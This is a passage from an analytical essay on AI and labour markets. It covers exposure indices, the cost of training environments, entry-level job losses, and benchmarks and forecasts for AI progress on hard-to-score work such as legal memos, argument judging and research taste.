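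The formula is a bigger weakness because it averages the dimensions, so high scores on some can offset a low score on one that is essential for training. A task that scored 10 on everything except verification, where it scored 1, would average 8.875 and have an index of 87.5. That is higher than any occupation in the ranking, even though training would have no reliable reward. Such extreme cases must be rare, since one common factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight scores. This common factor could mean that the conditions for practice tend to occur together, or that the model's overall assessment of a task influences every score.

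Weighting tasks by importance also makes almost no difference. Weighted and unweighted scores correlate at 0.9995, so an occupation's score is practically a plain average over whichever tasks O*NET lists. A task that fills half the week can count the same as one that takes an hour a month.

The physical gate is deliberate, because the index covers only practice in software. A zero doesn't mean that machines can't learn the work, since robots also practise in simulators, as the table tennis and drone results showed. The index is best read as a ranking of digital work only.

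Nobody has yet checked the index against what firms automate. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call this the natural next step. The most informative occupations would be those where the two measures differ, because almost any measure would correctly predict that AI will affect payroll clerks before stonemasons.

### The cost of building practice environments

Even for a task that suits practice, somebody has to pay for the environment. This is a fixed cost, since building a simulated claims office costs the same whether it replaces the work of ten people or ten thousand. Building it pays if

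n · h · (w − m) · T > F

Here n is the number of workers who do the task, h is the hours each spends on it per year, w is the hourly wage, m is the cost of having a machine do an hour's worth of the work, T is the number of years before the environment is out of date, and F is the cost of building it.

Suppose the environment costs $5 million (F) and lasts two years, each worker spends 200 hours a year on the task, the wage is $30 an hour and the machine costs $5 an hour. Automating the task then saves $10,000 per worker over the two years, so the project needs at least 500 workers to break even. At a wage of $20 it needs about 833, which matters for the ranking because some of the highest-scoring occupations are poorly paid. If 50,000 people do the task at $30 an hour, the environment pays for itself in about a week.

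A company with 40 claims clerks would never build this environment for itself, but a developer that sells to the whole insurance industry would. AI is therefore likely to surpass people first at tasks that many firms do the same way, while work that differs between employers, like the biologist's, is less exposed.

Developers can lower the cost by sharing environments between occupations. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink mention start-ups that build a virtual workplace with an email inbox, a chat account and a web browser, which could serve for many office jobs. Firms can also record real work, as Meta has begun to do by capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents. If AI learns to build good environments by itself, as Patel expects, F could fall so far that it would be worth building one even for the 40 clerks.

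### A loop between data and automation

Recording work in order to automate it creates a loop. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an economy with this loop, in which labour "trains its own replacement". Each task produces data as a by-product, and the data make machines more productive at that task. Machines take over the task once they are cheaper than people, and the extra output produces more data.

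How far automation goes depends on two numbers. The first, η, measures how much data help. If η is 0.5, four times as much data makes machines twice as productive. The other, σ, measures how easily the economy can use more of one task's output in place of another's. For two tasks that machines already do, output, and therefore the flow of new data, is proportional to

D^(η · σ)

where D is the amount of data on the task. Suppose one task has four times as much data as another, and η is 0.5. If σ is 1, the data-rich task produces new data twice as fast. That is less than four times, so the other task gradually catches up. If σ is 3, it produces new data eight times as fast, and its lead grows.

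Machines eventually take over all tasks if σ is at most 1/η, which is 2 in this example. If σ is higher, automation can stop partway, with machines concentrated in a few data-rich tasks. But automation is complete in the long run, whatever the values of σ and η, if data from each task also help with related tasks and chains of these links connect the whole economy.

In the model, wages grow without limit if tasks are easy to substitute and automation stays partial. If automation becomes complete, wages rise at first and then stagnate, because the gains from better machines and the losses from having fewer tasks left for people cancel out.

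Full automation would still take a long time. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, like the curve in the power law of practice. For example, people might do 40% of tasks after 10 years, 20% after 20 and 10% after 40. Machines could do the tasks that people still do, but people would be cheaper. When Farboodi and colleagues let the stock of machines grow in their model, output rises without limit within a finite time while wages stagnate.

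These results describe a simplified economy and include no dates for the changes they predict. Two of the model's assumptions are especially doubtful. It assumes that data never lose their value, but when a laboratory changes its stain, its old slides become less useful. It also ties data to production, so it describes driving and office work better than mathematics or chess, where a machine can practise without producing anything that people buy. The model's explanation of why automation spreads unevenly is more persuasive than its long-run forecasts.

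### Young workers in exposed occupations

Records of how people use chatbots are broadly consistent with the exposure rankings, since most use is for information work. But they can't be used to test what is new about the 2026 index, because they don't cover work such as running a power station's control room.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment at a fixed set of American firms whose payrolls are processed by ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, measured by β. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass displacement.

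Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people into the exposed jobs, not dismissing more of them.

Anthropic's data on how people use Claude give the best hint that AI is involved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated uses in which Claude does the task from uses in which it helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in how common the first kind of use was in an occupation. The second kind had no such effect, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment.

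Three findings weaken the case:

- *Education.* Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 points to 9. This is hard to interpret, because education could be a separate cause or the reason AI affects these jobs, if it is best at what colleges teach.
- *Earlier trends.* Exposed occupations did unusually well for young workers during the pandemic. Their lead rose 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell by 30. Some of the fall was therefore a return to normal, but that can't explain the last 17 points.
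- *National data.* From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in a large government survey, with a range of uncertainty that includes zero. ADP's sample has more large firms and more exposed occupations than the country as a whole.

Interest rates look like a weaker explanation. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them barely changed the estimate, and the gap kept growing after rates peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for AI to be the main cause, since ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year.

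Results also depend on how exposure is measured. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes an earlier study that compared unemployment among more and less exposed workers using five different measures. Three showed no difference, and two showed a gap of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. Unemployment may also be the wrong outcome to measure if AI mainly affects who gets hired.

The losses among young workers are compatible with the 2026 index, which puts the highest exposure in the middle of the career ladder. The index gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so a junior accountant scores the same as a senior one. Entry-level jobs score lower overall because more of them are in physical occupations. The payroll data separate junior from senior workers within an occupation, and they suggest that this difference matters more than the one between occupations.

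Experience may protect older workers because it gives them knowledge that is hard to write down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found faster growth for mid-career and senior workers in occupations that rely on such knowledge, even among occupations with similar shares of graduates. People acquire much of this knowledge by repetition at work, so a firm that stops hiring beginners also stops giving them the practice they need to learn it.

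### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on office careers. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. The number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Like the payroll study, the report attributes the gap to hires that firms never made. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its recent average in industries that use a lot of AI, but it hardly changed across the wider economy.

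The size of the shortfall depends on the trend line. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in a similar set of office sectors grew by 1.9% a year, and finds 3 million jobs missing, or about 8%, compared with 1.5 million, or about 4.5%, in the November report. Levanon is the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, so these two very different estimates come from the same organisation. Neither figure measures how many jobs AI took, because a trend line shows only what would have happened if earlier growth had continued, and a great deal changed after 2019.

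Weak demand for office work is probably not the main cause. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the core office sectors had fallen by 1.9% since November 2022 while their output kept growing. AI could explain this, but so could firms reducing the surplus staff they had hired during the pandemic. The November report lists that hiring boom and higher interest rates as other possible causes.

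Several researchers have tried a more direct test, comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. But firms choose whether to adopt, and a firm already planning to shrink may buy AI for that reason. Other firms may stop hiring before they buy any AI because they expect it to do the work soon.

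## Predicting progress on work that is hard to score

How far automation spreads in office jobs will depend largely on work without a clear score, such as weighing an argument, advising a client or choosing the next experiment. Forecasts about such work often confuse how far behind AI is with how fast it is improving. A lag in months helps keep the two apart. If ability doubles every d months, and AI is better at easily scored work by a factor of g, then

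lag = d · log₂ g

Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours when success is easy to score, but only one hour when it is hard to score, and both lengths double every six months. Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, so AI's progress on hard-to-score tasks lags by two years. A year later, the lengths are 64 hours and 4 hours. The gap has grown from 15 hours to 60, but the lag is still two years.

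### Three forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expects the lag to stay short, at a couple of years. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026), he argues that people see AI doing worse at these tasks and wrongly conclude that it isn't improving at them. He gives three reasons to expect fast progress. Tasks vary in how easy they are to verify, and the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to verify but take longer. Skills also carry over from tasks that are easy to check to tasks that aren't. Finally, AI may discover more efficient learning algorithms, and that search is easy to score because a program can test whether an algorithm learns faster. He thinks four more years of current trends would probably make AI superhuman at many tasks that are hard to verify.

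The philosopher Toby Ord argued in June 2026 that less skill will transfer to work that is hard to score, and that progress on it will level off at a lower point. If he is right, the lag will keep growing, because AI may never reach some levels on this work that it has already reached elsewhere.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This is compatible with Todd's view because, as in the example above, the gap measured in hours of work can widen while the lag stays at two years. Todd would be wrong only if the lag itself were growing.

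Conclusive evidence about AI progress on work that is hard to score is difficult to find, because measuring progress requires a score, and once a score exists, developers can usually train on it. A benchmark may therefore show fast progress on work that people considered hard to score, when that work became scorable only because experts spent months writing the test.

### Judging arguments

Philosophical argument looks like an extreme case of work that is hard to score, because experts disagree about the right conclusions. LMCA, a benchmark by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, avoids this problem because raters judge only how good each argument is. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 560 short texts, each taking a position on decision theory, philosophy or the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated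 the arguments using a detailed rubric, and models then rate the same arguments.

According to Epoch AI, a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average:

correlation = average of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / (sₓ · sᵧ)

Here x and y are the two ratings of an argument, x̄ and ȳ are their averages, and sₓ and sᵧ measure how widely each set of ratings varies. If the experts give three arguments 2, 5 and 8, and a model gives them 4, 7 and 10, the correlation is 1. A model can therefore score well by spotting which arguments are better, even if it rates all of them too highly. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because human ratings are noisy.

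LMCA makes up 60% of a wider index, whose scores have risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Another part of the index consists of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, which have definite answers. Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of those right, while the best models are still well below the ceiling on LMCA. We would expect this gap if hard-to-score skills lag, but the decision theory questions may just be easier.

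LMCA is a limited test of the dispute because it can show AI catching up with experts but not surpassing them. A model that judged arguments better than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them, just as a Go program scored on predicting a professional's moves loses points for finding a better one. Also, Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score largely means agreeing with one careful researcher.

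The ratings can also be used for training. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) brings out models' ability to evaluate such arguments. It suggests using the method to build reward models, which supply the scores for reinforcement learning. This supports Todd's claim that verifiability is a matter of degree, but it also means future gains on LMCA may be weak evidence of progress on questions nobody has rated.

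Models do much worse at judging research proposals. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. They agreed so little at first that the team had them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The team then kept only the pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. An expert would agree with the resulting answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed on 60%, and random guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, chance could move the model's figure by about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

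### Legal work

Todd's most striking example is a benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for law firms. He writes that GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the benchmark's tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task in which a law firm partner asks for a memo on the planned $458 million purchase of an invented software company. The agent has to search a folder of documents for contracts that would change or end if the company were sold, judge the risk of each and recommend what to do. Experts planted nine legal issues in the documents and wrote 57 pass-or-fail criteria for the memo. The task counts as complete only if the memo meets all 57, because a missed issue could change the price of the deal.

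This rule makes progress look more sudden than it is. The public benchmark has 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. If a model meets each criterion with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a task with probability p⁶⁰:

| Chance of meeting one criterion | Chance of meeting all 60 |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.006% |
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 4.6% |
| 98% | 30% |
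| 99% | 55% |

A model that improves steadily from 85% to 90% seems to make no progress, and then its completion rate rises sharply. The rise from 0% to 16% therefore doesn't show that legal skill suddenly improved.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives the November results on 120 private tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria and completed 16.25% of the tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 96.3% and 27.1%. If its misses were independent, Argon would have completed only about 10% of tasks with 60 criteria, so its mistakes must be concentrated in the harder tasks. The starting and ending results in Todd's comparison come from different versions of the test. Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that nobody could meet, and Vals AI has repaired the software that runs the agents. Vals AI warns against comparing results from the two versions. Progress was probably still fast,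 but its exact speed is unknown.

Even 75,000 criteria left out something lawyers care about. Harvey's studies found that invented facts strongly affected which work lawyers preferred. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore gives no credit for a document with a serious invented fact, however many criteria it meets:

| Model | Criteria met | Serious invented facts per task | Final score |
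|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

The model that met the most criteria in this group also invented the most facts and came last, so a law firm using the original rubric to select software would have made a poor choice.

The legal benchmark shows how work that is hard to score can be scored against a list of criteria. Grupen and colleagues say developers can use each criterion as a reward in training. *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5* (Morano, 2026) reports that further training raised the share of criteria one model met from 85.3% to 91.3%. Such gains support Todd's argument for professions that can write down what good work contains. They don't show how well AI would persuade a nervous client to settle, a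 task for which nobody has written a rubric.

### Choosing experiments

AI developers care particularly about research taste, which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* measures design and interpretation. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate AI agent writes the code and runs it, and the model uses the results to plan the next experiment. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

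The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about one thirtieth of the experts' cost. It surpassed the human baseline on this measure, but the size of its lead is very uncertain because there were only eight tasks.

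The leading models have quickly become better at reaching a good result with little computing, but the best result they can reach has improved much more slowly. Their compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no clear acceleration. At these rates, the compute multiplier would grow by a factor of 16 in a year, and quality by a factor of about 1.8.

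All eight tasks are easy to score, usually in under ten minutes, so the main result can't settle the dispute over transfer. But the team also made versions of four tasks in which the model couldn't see its score or find out how submissions would be scored. Hiding the score cut Opus 5.0's multiplier from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. So the newer model was 8 times as efficient as the older one with the score visible and about 9.5 times as efficient with it hidden.

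This is the best available test of whether hiding the score lowers performance or slows improvement. It roughly halved performance but didn't noticeably slow the improvement from one model to the next. If ability doubles every three months, losing half of it puts a model only three months behind. The evidence is thin because it comes from two models and four tasks, and neither drop was statistically significant. The tasks also resemble ones that developers can score in training, so they required little transfer of skill.

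The models still had weaknesses. Strong human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions that the team classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the experts' submissions, so the test may leave little room for originality. It also supplies the research problem, and choosing one may be the part of taste that is hardest to score.

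### Research tasks at OpenAI

Real research at an AI company is a better test, because nobody designed it to be scored. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its own researchers use agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
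|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If success on the shorter tasks rose steadily, it passed 35% in late June or early July. Success on the longer tasks reached that level three or four months later, in October. But OpenAI points out that researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over, so better models may account for only part of the increase.

Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If ease of checking were all that mattered, one would expect the opposite order, because developers can test and time that code, while deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes some judgement. The coding tasks may just be harder, but the example shows that an easy check doesn't guarantee fast progress.

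These success rates also depend on someone deciding whether the agent succeeded. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers still complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI also notes that an earlier set of OpenAI charts left out uncertain outcomes, which can overstate agents' success on hard-to-score work, where outcomes are most often uncertain.

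### Persuasion and writing

AI has already surpassed experts on some measures of persuasion, even though persuasion seems to be a soft skill. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI changed people's minds more than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

This is strong evidence about persuasion but weak evidence about work that is hard to score, because a donation can be measured within minutes of the attempt and a developer could reward a model for it directly. It is much harder to score whether donors still thought well of their decision a year later. Soft skills are therefore not always hard to score, and sceptics who assume they are will be surprised by progress in skills like persuasion.

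Writing is similar when readers choose between two short texts. Todd cites a New York Times quiz in which readers preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time. He also reports that about 20% of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and that they earned about 10% of revenue. By those figures, they earned less than half as much per book as other books did. Sales and first impressions of a paragraph are weak evidence of whether a model could write a novel that people still read in 30 years.

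Overall, the evidence favours Todd on work that experts can score with enough effort, but there is almost no direct evidence for either side on work that nobody scores. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, but only on clearly defined tasks. John Schulman told Patel that people greet each new model as a breakthrough, then find after a month that it "starts to feel dumb". If that keeps happening, benchmarks may not measure something that people notice only after long use.

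### One set of scores, three forecasts

Ord's plateau hasn't appeared in the scores so far, but the start of a curve often gives little sign of where it will end. Suppose an invented test of professional judgement has a human baseline of 80, and the best model's score has risen from 20 to 60 in two years. One forecaster fits a straight line:

score = 40 + 10.2x

where x is the number of half-years since November 2025. Another fits an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly at first and then levels off at a ceiling L:

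score = L / (1 + e^(−(a + bx)))

The best fit has a = −0.056 and b = 0.537 with a ceiling of 82, and a = 0.060 and b = 0.570 with a ceiling of 78.

| | Score | Straight line | Ceiling of 82 | Ceiling of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 20 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| May 2025 | 29 | 29.8 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| November 2025 | 40 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| May 2026 | 51 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 50.9 |
| November 2026 | 60 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 59.9 |
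| November 2027 | ? | 80.8 | 73.0 | 71.1 |
| Reaches 80 | | November 2027 | May 2029 | Never |

The straight line and the two S-curves all fit every score to within a point. The S-curves fit slightly better here, but ordinary noise in benchmark scores would easily hide the difference. One more year of results would show whether the straight line was wrong, but would barely separate the S-curves' two ceilings, only one of which is high enough for AI to match people.

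A forecaster therefore needs a reason from outside the data to choose a curve. Scores on a test that measures agreement with experts have a known ceiling, because the experts disagree with each other. Human level is not a natural ceiling for a skill that AI can practise against an exact check, as Go and chess showed. Nobody knows which of these cases unscored work resembles more, and Todd and Ord disagree mainly about this.

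Real forecasts differ in the same way. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to approach its ceiling in about a year. Todd extends the trend since 2023 and expects models to match experts in the first half of 2028. In TasteVal, models also had to predict the results of experiments, and chance variation limits how accurate those predictions can be. Models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and that limit, and on an S-curve, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

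One uncertain rate can change a much larger forecast. When TasteVal put its three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI development, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. TasteVal calls this a naive extrapolation, which is fair because the trend covers less than a year and tasks on a single chip.

METR warns in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that good data for such trends is also getting harder to collect.

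### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have predicted AI progress both too early and too late. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19. Even in 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed that it would take perhaps ten more years, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

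More recent forecasts about mathematics were also too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, gave it a 2.3% chance on average, and experts gave it 8.6%. An AI won gold in July 2025. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved about nine years before forecasters had expected.

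Forecasts about whole jobs have more often been too optimistic. Examples include Hinton's prediction about radiologists and promises of driverless cars everywhere by 2020. People remember spectacular mistakes, so these cases aren't a random sample. Still, they fit the earlier sections' argument that forecasters underestimate what practice can do once a task has an exact score, and that they overlook the unscored parts of a job.

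### The 2026 medians for professional work

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century.

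These dates are not directly comparable with Todd's much earlier one of four years. Todd is talking about many tasks, while the panel had to consider every occupation, so its answer depends on the last one in which AI surpasses people. Suppose there were only 20 such occupations, and AI had a 90% chance of surpassing people in each by 2040, independently of the others. The chance of it surpassing people in all 20 by then would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Someone could therefore expect AI to surpass people in most office occupations by 2040 and still give 2050 as the date for all of them.

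The panel also answered before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and the institute's earlier panel had badly underestimated progress in mathematics. This is a good reason to expect earlier dates than the panel gave for work that can be checked exactly, but a weaker one for work such as psychotherapy or running a company, where the proofs provide little evidence and a reliable score may take years.
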